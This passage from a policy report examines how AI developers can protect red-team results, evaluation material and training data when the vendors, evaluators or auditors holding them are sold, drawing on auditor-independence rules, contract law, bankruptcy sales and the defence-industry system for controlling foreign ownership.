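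Agencies can also deal with impaired objectivity by giving the conflicted task to a different company, doing it themselves or declining to award the contract. A senior official can waive the rules if applying them would not serve the government's interest. A waiver may be reasonable when only one company can do the work, but it leaves the conflict in place.

The rules also require a contractor that needs other companies' proprietary information for its work to sign agreements with those companies. The contractor must agree to protect the information and use it only for that work, and the contracting officer collects copies of the agreements. A developer whose model the Army was testing could thus have a direct promise from the vendor, which no official would insist on in ordinary commercial testing.

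### Who may own a financial auditor

Investors rely on auditors to check companies' accounts, although the companies choose and pay the auditors. US law tries to keep auditors honest partly by limiting their financial ties to the companies they audit. Under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, an auditor of a public company cannot hold shares in that company, and the company cannot invest in its auditor. The auditor also loses its independence if the company's officers or directors own more than 5 percent of the audit firm. The auditor's fee cannot depend on what it finds, and it cannot keep the company's books or design the financial systems it will later audit.

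State licensing laws also limit who can own an accounting firm, whether or not the firm audits the owner. They generally require licensed accountants to hold more than half of the firm's votes and financial interests. The model law for the states requires the remaining owners to be individuals who work in the firm or an affiliated business. A software company or an investment fund therefore could not simply buy an audit firm.

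Private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and usually sell them some years later, get around this by splitting the accounting firm in two. Licensed accountants keep the part that signs audits, while the private equity firm buys into a separate company that does the tax and consulting work. That company usually also employs most of the staff and supplies offices and technology to the audit firm for a fee. TowerBrook invested in EisnerAmper this way in 2021, and New Mountain Capital did the same with Grant Thornton's US business in 2024.

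The accountants can still control what goes into an audit report, but they depend on the other company for staff and computers, and that company can earn most of the income. An investor that wants higher profits could press for cheaper audits without owning any shares in the audit firm. In 2022 the SEC's acting chief accountant warned audit firms planning such deals that investors, and businesses those investors control, could create new threats to independence. For example, a fund might own part of a company that the firm audits.

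The ownership limits apply to businesses licensed as accounting firms. A firm that only tests AI models does not need this licence, so a developer, a competitor or a fund can buy all of it.

### Audits under the White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They promised to set up internal controls and a team to check them, and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. They also agreed to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who would assess whether the controls are effective, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

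The promises are voluntary. President Trump called them "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce them. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

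The Accord does not define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the Accord does not say who is qualified, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells AI audits, so it would benefit from rules that favoured established auditors, but the complaint is accurate. A developer that owned part of its auditor could still argue that the auditor was independent because it had a separate board.

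Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to submit to outside reviews of their work. Disclosure would help the public judge a report, but it would not stop a developer from buying the auditor later. Auditors would have to update their disclosures whenever their ownership changed.

Accountants are also entering the market for AI audits. Their US professional body, the AICPA, has joined with AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. Together they combine an established security examination with technical tests that AIUC repeats every quarter. Only a licensed accounting firm can issue the report on the security examination, so the ownership limits would apply to that firm but not automatically to a separate company that ran the technical tests, even though its staff might handle far more dangerous material.

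### The Illinois audit law

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory under SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The version passed by the state Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. From 2028, they must hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow the law's safety requirements.

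That version bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that ordinary payment for the audit does not count as a financial interest, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The audit report must describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest and list any that affect the people who did the audit.

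| Situation | White House Accord | Illinois Senate version | SEC rules for public companies' auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company owns shares in its auditor | No specific rule | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The auditor owns shares in the company | No specific rule | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The fee depends on the result | No specific rule | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The company's directors own shares in the auditor | No specific rule | No specific rule | Forbidden above 5 percent |
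| A competitor owns the auditor | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule, but state licensing laws limit such ownership |

If a developer bought its own auditor, it would clearly have to hire a different one for the next audit. It is less clear what would happen to an audit already under way, because the text restricts whom a developer can "retain" and doesn't mention a later change of owner.

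The bill's ban on financial interests mentions only the developer and the auditor, not their affiliates, which the bill defines as companies under the same control. The bill does count affiliates' revenue when deciding which developers are large enough to cover. If a developer's parent company bought the auditor, the developer might argue that it had no interest of its own. A court could reject this as an obvious evasion, but clearer wording would settle the matter. The same gap could help an investment fund that owned both the auditor and a large stake in the developer.

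The bill does not stop a competitor from owning a developer's auditor. The auditor would have access to all the material it reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of the developer's published safety documents. A developer would be unlikely to choose such an auditor knowingly, but a competitor could buy the firm after the audit began.

The developer can reduce what the buyer would get by requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and by restricting note-taking and copying. If it used these powers fully, the auditor's own computers would hold little that a new owner could take. But the auditors would need some notes to support their conclusions, and very strict limits could make it harder for them to challenge the developer's account.

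## What customers can secure by contract before a sale

A developer can limit what an auditor copies because it sets the terms of the audit. Developers and government agencies can write similar limits into any vendor contract, along with rules for what happens if the vendor changes owners. These terms don't depend on the buyer's nationality or on harm to competition, so they can cover sales that neither CFIUS nor the FTC would stop. But the vendor has to accept them before the sale, and most work only if the vendor keeps its promises.

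Many contracts already forbid the vendor from assigning them without the customer's consent, but this restriction often doesn't cover a sale of the vendor itself.

### Why a ban on assignment can miss a sale

To assign a contract is to transfer it to somebody else. A share purchase transfers nothing, because the same company still holds the contract.

In 2013 a Delaware court applied this reasoning to a common type of merger. The Swiss drug company Roche had bought BioVeris, an American company with rights to a technology used in medical tests, through a reverse triangular merger. In such a merger, the buyer sets up a subsidiary and merges it into the target, which survives as the buyer's subsidiary and keeps its property. Meso Scale Diagnostics had an agreement that nobody could assign BioVeris's rights to the technology without its consent, "by operation of law or otherwise". Meso Scale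 argued that the merger was still an assignment, partly because Roche had then laid off BioVeris's staff and closed its premises.

The judge, Donald Parsons, disagreed, as *Delaware Court Rules on Reverse Triangular Mergers and Anti-Assignment Provisions* (Gallardo, 2013) reported. The law firm BakerHostetler quotes his reasoning that a merger generally does not assign property that the surviving company owned before and after it. Parsons also observed that Meso Scale could have negotiated a change-of-control clause. A plain ban on assignment might therefore give an AI developer no right to object if a rival bought its vendor, dismissed the staff and kept the company as a shell that still held the developer's files.

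According to Potter Anderson's *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH*, the ruling settled a question that the same court had left open in 2011. It settled the question only for Delaware law. In 1991, a federal court in California treated a similar merger as a transfer of a software licence. A customer could argue for that approach in a state that has not settled the question, but a clear change-of-control clause would be much safer.

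US government contracts work similarly. If a buyer purchases a contractor's assets, it needs the government's agreement to take the contractor's place, through a novation agreement. Under FAR's *42.1204 Applicability of novation agreements* (2026), a share purchase doesn't require a novation agreement if the same company still controls the assets and does the work.

The contracting officer must look for significant conflicts of interest before accepting a buyer of assets, but the rule requires no such check after a share purchase. A model developer could therefore buy the shares of the firm evaluating its model for the Army without triggering a new check under this rule, although the contract's own terms might require one. Under the rule, a share purchase can still raise issues that the agency and the contractor should settle in a formal agreement. An agency that wants such an agreement should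 require it in the original contract, because a new owner has little reason to offer one.

The wording may soon change. The council in charge of the procurement rules released interim text for this part in September 2025 (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text*, 2025) and plans to revise the entire regulation (*FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, 2026).

### Terms that cover a new owner

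None of the other protections will start if the contract defines a change of control too narrowly. A definition based on a majority of the votes would have missed Meta's investment in Scale AI, after which several of Scale's customers reportedly left. A broader one could cover any transaction that gives a new party:

- 10 percent or more of any class of shares, with or without votes
- the right to appoint a director or send an observer to board meetings
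- a veto over the budget, senior appointments or the choice of customers
- the services of a founder, or of several people who worked on the customer's material

Meta's deal would have met the first and last of these tests. Many harmless deals would too, and a start-up that regularly raises money will not want to ask every customer's permission each time. As a compromise, the contract can require only notice of an ordinary minority investment, and give the customer stronger rights if the new party gains real control or competes with the customer. The contract can name competitors, but somebody has to keep the list current.

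| Term | What the vendor promises | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To tell the customer 14 days before signing a deal | The vendor has promised the buyer to keep the talks secret |
| Consent or exit | To get the customer's approval, or let it leave without penalty | Few vendors will give one customer a veto, and leaving may interrupt urgent work |
| Frozen access | To stop using the customer's files and systems once it gives notice | The vendor already has copies, and testing stops |
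| Return and deletion | To return the material, delete all other copies and certify this in writing | The person who signs doesn't know about every copy |
| Post-sale audit | To let an outside auditor inspect its systems after the sale | The auditor sees only what the systems recorded |

A right to refuse consent to a sale is stronger on paper than a right to end the contract, but a court is more likely to award the customer money than to undo a sale completed without consent. The customer would struggle to put a price on a leaked training method. The contract can set a sum in advance, though a court may refuse to enforce it if it looks like a punishment rather than an estimate of the loss. A court could also order the vendor to delay the sale, but only if the customer learns of it in time to ask.

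A customer should be able to end the contract after a sale without proving that the vendor did something wrong. Contractors often insist on a chance to fix a problem before the customer can end the contract, and they obtained one in a proposed federal clause on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Such a chance is fair if the vendor has missed a deadline, but it makes little sense if the customer objects to the vendor's new owner.

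The federal clause proposed by the General Services Administration (GSA) shows what a large customer may demand. According to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*, the March 2026 draft required suppliers to keep government data separate from other customers' data, not to train models on it, and to delete it all at the end of the contract and certify the deletion in writing. The June version would also bind developers, operators and service providers that have no direct contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The clause was still a proposal in August. Responses to it included the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

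Private developers also need terms that cover subcontractors. A data vendor may pass examples to smaller labelling firms, which would still have their copies after the vendor deleted its own.

Whether a developer can get any of these terms depends on how much the vendor needs its business. Google was Scale's largest customer and could have bargained hard. A small developer may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. It will probably have more success asking for short retention periods and deletion of its data than for a say in who buys the vendor.

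### What the promises don't reach

Notifying customers before signing conflicts with the secrecy that buyers usually want during talks. If either company is listed on a stock exchange, a leak could also move its share price. The vendor can avoid making conflicting promises by telling every bidder at the start that it must warn its customers before it signs. If the buyer refuses, the vendor could at least freeze its own access to the customer's systems without naming the buyer, although the customer would guess that something was happening.

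Before they buy, bidders read the vendor's contracts, check how much each customer pays and may ask for samples of the vendor's work. A rival that decides not to buy still knows what it read. A customer's contract should therefore forbid the vendor to show bidders any of the customer's material and require it to hide customers' names in the financial records bidders see. Even so, a rival might recognise a large customer from the size of its payments.

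A vendor may still have copies of a customer's data after certifying its deletion. Companies back up their systems automatically, and removing one customer's files from an old backup can be difficult, so contracts often let backups expire on their normal schedule. A tester may also have saved a copy on a vendor-owned laptop without the knowledge of the person certifying deletion.

The vendor will also have produced new material from the customer's files, such as a summary of which attacks work best or a grading guide adapted for another client. A clause about returning "customer data" may not cover this material. Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. *Customer data for AI use* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of a manufacturer that shares twenty years of equipment-failure records with an AI supplier. Even without names or serial numbers, the supplier can learn from the records which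 warning signs come before a failure. Similarly, an attack that gets past a model's refusals still works after someone deletes the developer's name from the file.

If the vendor trains a shared model on the records, the manufacturer's competitors may benefit without ever seeing them. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak" and notes that deleting the source files doesn't necessarily delete what the model learned. It is better for the contract to forbid such training from the start. The contract can also require the vendor to delete any model trained in breach of the ban, as the FTC required of the photo app Everalbum in 2021. But the manufacturer would first have to discover the training, and a vendor with poor records may not know which files went into which model.

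A contract can require each of the vendor's employees to sign a confidentiality agreement, but it can't make them forget what they know. A tester who knows that a certain kind of attack works will have trouble ignoring this when testing another model. A rival that buys the vendor gains these employees without having to recruit them. The contract could keep them off the rival's competing projects for a year, much as the FTC's order did for some Broadcom employees. The customer has less power if they resign and join the rival directly, because California, where many AI companies are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that bar people from working for a competitor.

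### Leaving less on the vendor's machines

Customers can rely less on these promises if they control how the vendor stores and uses their material. The most thorough method is to have the vendor's staff test inside the customer's own systems, so that inputs, outputs and notes stay on the customer's servers. Anthropic's feedback platforms show that this is possible even with a large workforce, but it is not perfectly secure, since contractors took a key to Anthropic's models.

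Customer-hosted testing also gives the customer more power over the vendor. A developer that hosts the testing might read an evaluator's notes before the evaluator has reached a conclusion, or cut off access when the results look bad. The evaluator may not want to put its best attacks on the developer's servers. The developer would still run the computers even if an agreement gave the evaluator a private workspace and a fixed period of access.

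If the vendor needs to store the material itself, the customer can hold the encryption keys. The vendor's servers then contain only encrypted files, which its software can unlock only through a service the customer controls. When the customer withdraws the key, any copies that depend on it become unreadable, including those in backups, so nobody has to find and delete each one. The customer can also log requests to unlock files, so it might notice if somebody opened thousands of them the week before a sale.

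A customer that holds the encryption keys can still lose control of its data, because the contractor's staff need readable text to do their work. An employee who can open a file can usually copy it. A tester can photograph a screen, and a program can save a decrypted copy that the customer's key no longer controls. Customer-held keys therefore protect old files well if a buyer finds them, but they offer little protection if the buyer tells current staff to keep copies.

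A short retention period limits how much data a sale can expose. If the vendor's system automatically deletes results after 30 days, a new owner gets at most the last month's results, plus whatever remains in backups. But evaluators need records to defend their findings, and an auditor may have to keep some by law. The customer could store the older records and let the evaluator consult them, as long as the customer can't alter them.

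Of these protections, separate storage for each customer does the least to stop a new owner, who may gain control of all the storage areas at once. It mainly makes the other protections practical. A vendor that keeps one developer's files in a separate storage area, under a separate key, can delete or inspect them without touching anyone else's. In an asset sale, it can also transfer one customer's project without accidentally including another's.

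These designs suit different kinds of work. Red-teaming an unreleased model justifies customer-hosted testing because one leaked attack can do a lot of damage. For routine ratings, keys and short retention may be enough. The GSA clause calls for "eyes off" handling of government data, which presumably limits how far a supplier's staff can read it. A red-teaming firm could not work that way because its staff have to read the model's output.

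### When the vendor runs out of money

A contractor's insolvency can prevent a customer from enforcing some of the terms it most wants to use. Under US bankruptcy law, a clause that ends a contract because one party has gone bankrupt is generally unenforceable if both parties still have significant duties under it. A bankrupt company can often transfer such a contract to a buyer even if it bans assignment, and a clause that ends the contract because of the transfer may also fail. There are exceptions, including some patent and copyright licences. Once the company has filed for bankruptcy, a customer usually needs the court's permission to take property back.

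A customer is better protected if the contract states that the customer owns the material and the vendor holds it only to do the work, because a bankrupt company can normally sell only its own property. But the customer still has to notice the sale and assert its ownership before the files are transferred. Testing in the customer's own systems avoids much of this dispute because the vendor never has the files.

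People's data can be valuable in a bankruptcy. The genetic-testing company 23andMe held the genetic data of millions of customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Several states objected to its sale, but in June a judge approved a $305 million deal with TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki. TTAM promised to follow 23andMe's existing privacy policies and let customers delete their data.

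If a company in bankruptcy wants to sell personal data in a way that its privacy policy doesn't allow, the court appoints a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise on the sale. A developer's grading rules are not personal data, so selling them would not require an ombudsman, even if they revealed a lot about the developer's next model.

Spirit Airlines' bankruptcy is closer to the problem an AI developer might face. Spirit stopped flying in May 2026, and in August it chose Google as the buyer of an archive of its internal records, for $10 million. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Google planned to use the records to improve its AI models. The archive included 100 million emails, 500 million chat records and 516 collections of software code, according to court papers reported by PPC Land (2026). It also included supplier records and marked-up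 drafts of commercial contracts.

An AI vendor's archive could expose its customers in the same way. A developer's instructions, complaints and test results would remain in years of emails and chat messages even if the vendor had emptied the developer's folder. A deletion clause should therefore cover correspondence as well as datasets. Springshot, one of Spirit's software suppliers, objected that some of the data might be its intellectual property, according to Law360's *Spirit Data Sale To Google Draws Objection From Springshot*.

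Suppliers had only 66 hours to object. Spirit filed the notice naming Google at 10 p.m. on a Friday, and objections were due at 4 p.m. the following Monday. The court had authorised Spirit to sell its assets free and clear of other parties' claims. Spirit promised that it owned what it was selling, but that promise ended when the sale closed.

AI data companies were among the bidders. The data supplier Mercor became the backup buyer at $7.5 million. Early in the auction, it offered roughly $2 million more if it could remove identifying details with its own tools instead of a third party's, according to a court declaration described in CX Today's *Google’s Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question*. Mercor may have expected to keep more useful information that way, or to save money on the work. SiliconANGLE reported that Micro1, another data company, offered $12.5 million after the auction. If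 an AI vendor failed, similar companies might well bid for its files.

The original sale agreement had large gaps. Google could choose the firm that removed identifying details, and the firm had to keep related records linked, according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*. These links make the data more useful for training but also make people easier to identify. Google could pass the data on to any company that accepted the same restrictions. In *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), lawyers at a privacy group that opposed the sale in court, complained that the agreement's privacy terms mentioned only consumers, not employees.

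Fortune (2026) reported that the flight attendants' union also objected and won much better terms. The judge postponed the decision, and 121 federal lawmakers criticised the deal. Google then agreed to exclude employees' medical data, drug-test results and disciplinary records, and to let an independent assessor, chosen jointly with the union, check the anonymised data. The judge approved the sale on November 17 (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

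The union's success shows that a determined objector can change a bankruptcy sale even when the first deadline is only days away. But most of what the union won protects people's identities. An AI developer would need the court to exclude its material from the sale, because anonymised attacks and grading rules would be nearly as useful to a rival as the originals.

### One sale, from first talks to 90 days after closing

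Suppose a solvent red-teaming firm tests an unreleased model for an American developer and receives new test material every week. Their contract contains all the terms described above. The firm deletes working copies after 30 days but keeps backups for 60 days. A competing American developer decides to buy all the firm's shares, in a deal large enough to require notice to the merger agencies.

| Day | The sale | The customer's material |
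|---|---|---|
| 0 | The firm and the rival begin secret talks | The customer knows nothing and keeps sending material |
| 30 | The rival examines the firm's contracts and finances | The firm must withhold test results and customers' names |
| 46 | The firm warns its customer, 14 days before signing | The customer closes the firm's accounts and stops sending material |
| 60 | The two companies sign and announce the deal | The customer uses its right to leave |
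| 70 | The merger agencies' 30-day waiting period is under way | The firm returns the material, deletes its working copies and certifies this |
| 100 | The sale closes | The rival owns the firm, including its backups |
| 130 | The rival has owned the firm for 30 days | The last backup containing the customer's files expires |
| 190 | The rival has owned the firm for 90 days | An outside auditor finishes checking the firm's systems and records |

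The customer sends seven weekly batches between the first talks and the warning on day 46. Because of the 30-day limit, the firm's working files contain only the last four when the warning arrives. Without that limit, the firm could have every batch since the contract began.

The certificate on day 70 can be accurate even though the rival owns readable backups for a month after closing. The firm could destroy them early, or the customer could make them unreadable on day 70 by withdrawing its encryption key. If neither happens, the contract should forbid anyone from restoring the backups and require the firm to log any attempt.

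If the firm ignores its duty to give notice, the customer learns of the sale from the announcement on day 60, after sending two more batches. It still has 40 days before closing to get its files deleted. If the rival hires the testers on day 60 instead of buying the firm, the customer doesn't have those 40 days. It can close the testers' accounts that day, but they may start work for the rival the next morning.

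The audit on day 190 might find a restored backup or an unexplained file transfer, but it would probably not reveal whether a tester had described a successful attack to a new colleague in conversation.

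## Which FOCI protections could work for AI vendors

A customer's contract helps only if the vendor accepts the terms and follows them. FOCI agreements add directors with no ties to the owner and oversight by an agency that can inspect the company and cut off its work. AI vendors and their customers could copy much of this without a new law. But some of these protections work only because the government is the customer, decides what information is secret and can prosecute people who reveal it.

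### The system in seven pieces

| Piece | What carries over | What must change | What has no equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Power over the company counts, even if the owner never uses it | It must cover American competitors and developers whose models the vendor tests | An official decision about which information is secret |
| Disclosure | Questions about shares, loans, income and managers' other jobs | Customers, or somebody acting for them, must learn the answers | A government form on which lying is a crime |
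| Independent directors | No earlier ties, and a security committee without the owner's representatives | Knowledge of AI matters more than a clearance | Government approval of each director |
| Proxy control | The owner keeps its shares but gives up its votes | Somebody else must fund a vendor that loses money | An agency that can refuse to end the arrangement |
| Communication limits | Separate networks, logged visits and approval for shared staff | They must cover customers' orders and start before the sale closes | Security clearances for the people who know the secrets |
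| Inspection | Annual reports and meetings | A private auditor must do the work | An agency with legal authority over the company |
| Penalty | Loss of work | The owner should pay too | A ban on all federal contracts |

The test that triggers FOCI protections needs the biggest change, because the legal version in the eCFR covers only foreign parties. A version for AI vendors would have to cover owners that are tied to a hostile state, compete with one of the vendor's customers, or develop models that the vendor evaluates.

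The SF 328's definition of influence would suit evaluators better than the legal test does. The Department of Defense defines it there as "overt and covert efforts" that affect, among other things, a company's decisions, its relationships, and the accuracy and completeness of information. An owner's pressure on an evaluator to leave out a bad result would fit this definition, even if no secret leaked.

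Disclosure would be the easiest protection to copy. A vendor could answer most of the questions on the SF 328 with "competitor" in place of "foreign person". One attachment to the form would be especially useful because it requires any manager or director who also works for a foreign company to state how much time they spend on that company's work, how often they visit it and what they do in both jobs. Scale AI's customers would have wanted such a statement from Alexandr Wang in June 2025. A vendor wouldn't want to show every customer its full list of clients and investors, so an auditor could hold the answers and warn each customer only about the ties that affect it.

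According to the Defense Security Service's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding FOCI*, the ban on earlier ties extends to the immediate family of anyone nominated as an independent director. Directors also promise their "best efforts", which include reasonable inquiry, so they should not simply accept management's assurances. GAO found in 1996 that many did little more than accept them. A vendor's customers could specify the inquiries they expect directors to make, such as interviewing testers and checking access logs.

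Proxy control would be hard to apply to a start-up. DCSA requires a company under a proxy agreement to be viable without its owner. A red-teaming firm that loses money would fail this test if it depended on a new owner's cash, and an owner with no say in the business would have little reason to keep funding it.

To protect an AI vendor's files, limits on communication would have to start sooner than they do in the FOCI system. The Defense Security Service gave companies 45 days after an agreement took effect to submit drafts of their technology control and communications plans.

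Inspection and penalties depend most on the government's position, because the government can refuse to award contracts to a company that breaks its agreement. An AI developer can stop sending work to a vendor, but competing developers that agreed to boycott it together might break antitrust law. To penalize the owner as well as the vendor, customers could ask for a neutral third party to hold part of the purchase price for two years and pay it to them if the owner broke the rules.

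### The Scale AI deal if Meta had been foreign

Scale is a good test case for the FOCI rules because it works for the US military as well as private developers. *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026) lists the Department of War, the Defense Department's newer name, among Scale's customers. Suppose Meta had been a foreign company in June 2025, and Scale had held a clearance and classified contracts.

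Scale would have had to tell DCSA about the talks before signing anything, and to update its SF 328. DCSA would then have chosen an agreement based on who held the voting rights and whether Wang represented Meta.

If Meta's shares carried no votes and no right to a board seat, a resolution by Scale's board would normally have been enough. But the board would have had to promise that Meta's representatives would not hold any post that let them influence classified work. Wang worked for Meta and sat on Scale's board, so Scale could hardly have made that promise unless he resigned.

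If DCSA had treated Wang as Meta's representative on Scale's board, it would probably have required at least a security control agreement (SCA). Under an SCA, Scale would have needed at least one outside director and a security committee that excluded Wang. He could still have discussed prices, hiring and sales with the other directors.

Newcomer's source said Meta would give Wang its votes in Scale. If it did, DCSA might well have decided that Meta controlled Scale through him and required a special security agreement (SSA), which normally includes three outside directors. Scale would then have needed further approval for Top Secret work. The reported transfer of votes resembles a proxy agreement, but Wang's ties to both companies would have ruled him out as a proxy holder.

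His later promotion to chair would have been another problem. Under an SSA, the owner's representatives on the board have no clearance at the contractor, and DCSA would probably have objected to a chair who couldn't know about part of the company's work.

The timing would also have been difficult. If Meta had completed the purchase before Scale submitted a plan acceptable to DCSA, Scale could not have bid for new classified contracts until it submitted one.

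None of this would have done much for Google or OpenAI:

| What customers feared | Under an SCA | Under a proxy agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Meta would read their files | Any network controls would protect mainly government information | Separate networks would make this harder, but the proxy holders could approve sharing |
| Meta would learn what they were ordering | Wang could hear it at board meetings | Wang would leave the board, but Meta could still receive financial data |
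| Wang and his colleagues would remember past work | No protection | No protection against those who had already left |
| Scale would put Meta's orders first | The outside director would have to object only if classified work suffered | The security committee would have to approve contracts with Meta, but not on Google's behalf |

An SCA would therefore have protected the Army's secrets, but Google would still have had nearly all its reasons to leave. A proxy agreement would have helped more, mainly by removing Wang from the board. But Meta was investing partly to work more closely with Scale, so it might not have gone ahead on those terms.

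### Obstacles in the AI industry

AI safety material has no agreed classification. The government classifies its own information, but most red-team results belong to private developers. FOCI rules can cover unclassified material. Under the Department of Defense's manual, they also protect export-controlled information and all communications security material, classified or not. Somebody would still have to decide which AI safety material to protect. If developers decided, they might label too much as sensitive and prevent evaluators from publishing unwelcome findings. An attack on one model may become harmless as soon as the developer fixes the model, while a method that works on many models may stay dangerous for years. Each label would need a reason and an expiry date.

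No agency inspects AI vendors. DCSA would be the obvious choice, but it already struggles to inspect the contractors it has. The regulations contain one arrangement for companies outside ordinary defence contracting. As part of a programme to protect critical infrastructure, the Department of Homeland Security can sponsor a company under FOCI to receive classified information if the other agencies in charge of industrial security accept the plan for dealing with its foreign owner. A similar arrangement could let the government warn evaluators about spies. However, it would protect only the information the government gave the evaluators, not the files they held for customers.

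Few people both hold a clearance and know AI well. PolicyRisk's *DoD Updates Form to Keep Secrets Safe from Foreign Snoops* (2026) reports that about 256 people a year complete the questionnaire for outside directors and proxy holders. That figure includes the officials who nominate them, so there are even fewer candidates. The Defense Security Service kept no list of candidates and suggested that companies ask groups such as the Aerospace Industries Association. Many AI experts have worked for a large developer or own shares in one, which would disqualify them if that developer bought the vendor. Most vendors hold nothing classified, so their customers could drop the clearance requirement. They could then appoint a retired security official and, for example, a university researcher with no ties to the owner.

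DCSA allows only US citizens living in the United States to hold management posts that need a clearance. Annotators work in many countries and in very large numbers, so no comparable vetting could cover everyone who uses Anthropic's feedback platforms. Even the SF 328 instructions allow for the fact that a contractor cannot ask every supplier whether it is foreign. A vendor could instead give red-teaming to a small, vetted team and show its other annotators one task at a time without naming the customer. This would not work for every task, because some customers want annotators who understand the whole project.

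Ownership rules are slow to apply to venture-funded start-ups. A start-up may take on new investors every year or two, and those investors may also own part of a customer's competitor. A 5 percent threshold like the one on the SF 328 would cover many of them. If every funding round needed a full review, the start-up could run out of money while it waited. A more practical rule would require a short declaration for each round and a full review only for investors who get a board seat, a veto or detailed reports about customers.

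FOCI rules don't stop employees from taking knowledge with them when they leave, but employees who handle classified information face criminal penalties for revealing it, even after they change jobs. An AI tester has usually signed only a confidentiality agreement. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime, but it would be hard to prove that a former tester had remembered an attack rather than thought of it independently. A vendor can reduce the damage by limiting how many customers' projects each tester sees, but this makes testers less useful, since someone who has attacked several models is often better at finding the next weakness.

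### Verstein's case for covering American owners

Verstein argues that the government should be able to use FOCI-style controls at more companies but should use them less often. He would make them available even for companies whose shareholders are all American, if those shareholders might accept national security risks for profit. For example, he thinks Boeing, which earned about 58 percent of its revenue outside the United States in 2014, may face more foreign pressure than a Maryland company with a few Canadian shareholders, although only the Maryland company can come under FOCI.

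The SF 328 covers foreign income, and the regulations list reducing that income as a possible remedy for foreign influence. DCSA could therefore question an American-owned vendor that earned much of its money in China, but not merely because the American owner had a reason to misuse the vendor's information.

Verstein gives several reasons for restraint:

- Many leaks now come from cyberattacks, which independent directors do little to prevent.
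- An agreement can give officials an excuse to keep a contractor they should drop.
- Contractors pass on the cost through higher prices or lower quality.
- Companies that dislike the rules may refuse government work, leaving fewer and more expensive suppliers.

His argument for covering American owners is about national security, so it would apply to an American company that might sell red-team results to a hostile government, but not to Meta learning about Google's next model. To cover commercial competitors, a government would need another reason, such as the danger that leaked attacks pose to the public or the need for credible evaluations. Those reasons are fairly strong for red-team results and for firms that evaluate models, but weak for ordinary ratings, where the harm is mostly commercial and customers can negotiate their own protection.

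Verstein's warning about fewer suppliers would also apply to AI. The companies that would pay the most for an evaluator are often the ones that would do the most damage by owning it. If strict rules drove those buyers away, investors might put less money into new evaluators. Developers would then have to test more of their own models or rely on a few large firms, each of which would hold more companies' secrets. But an evaluator that can raise money only by promising investors a sale to a developer is unlikely to stay independent for long.

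Verstein also suggests paying some directors partly in the contractor's shares, because they would lose money if the government stopped using the contractor. This might suit a data vendor, since a leak could drive away its customers. It would be a bad idea for an evaluator, whose directors would gain from pleasing the developers that hire it. Verstein suggests tailoring each agreement to the company as well, but AI vendors would probably need standard forms, at least until auditors gained some experience.

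### Security proposals written for AI

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, is the best-known proposal for protecting model weights. Published by RAND, an American research organisation, it describes 38 ways of stealing weights, including through vendors with access to a developer's information. It sets out five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to resisting the most capable states. It recommends that developers keep weights on a few closely controlled systems, give fewer people access to them and prepare for insider threats.

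Much of RAND's advice would also work for red-team results. A new owner is like an insider who can give the vendor's staff orders, so it helps if the vendor keeps few copies of the results and no single manager can open them all. But RAND's work concentrates on theft from developers, and a company that has legally bought a vendor may not need to steal the results to get them.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. To limit leaks, it suggests technical controls, secure workspaces and legal agreements. These measures would leave less material on an evaluator's own machines if the evaluator were sold.

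Most proposals about ownership have come from within the industry, including from Anthropic and the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman. Neither of their proposals covers what should happen to an evaluator's existing files if a customer's competitor buys the evaluator.

### An illustrative scheme

The following scheme is only an example of how customers could combine these protections. The protection depends on the material and the buyer, and if more than one row applies, the vendor follows the strictest.

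| Material or work | Buyer | Protection | Enforcer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ratings | Any company without ties to a hostile state | Notice, a right to leave, and deletion | Each customer, under its contract | Notice 14 days before signing; deletion before closing |
| Alignment data | A competitor of a customer | One independent director, separate storage, and no financial data by customer for the owner | An auditor approved by the customers | Before closing |
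| Red-team results for unreleased or very capable models | A competitor, or an allied foreign company | More independent directors than owner's directors, separate networks, logged contacts, and part of the price held back | The same auditor, plus CFIUS if it sets conditions | Before closing |
| Evaluations of the buyer's own models | The developer that sells those models | The vendor stops evaluating them | Customers, and any regulator that requires independent audits | When the companies sign |
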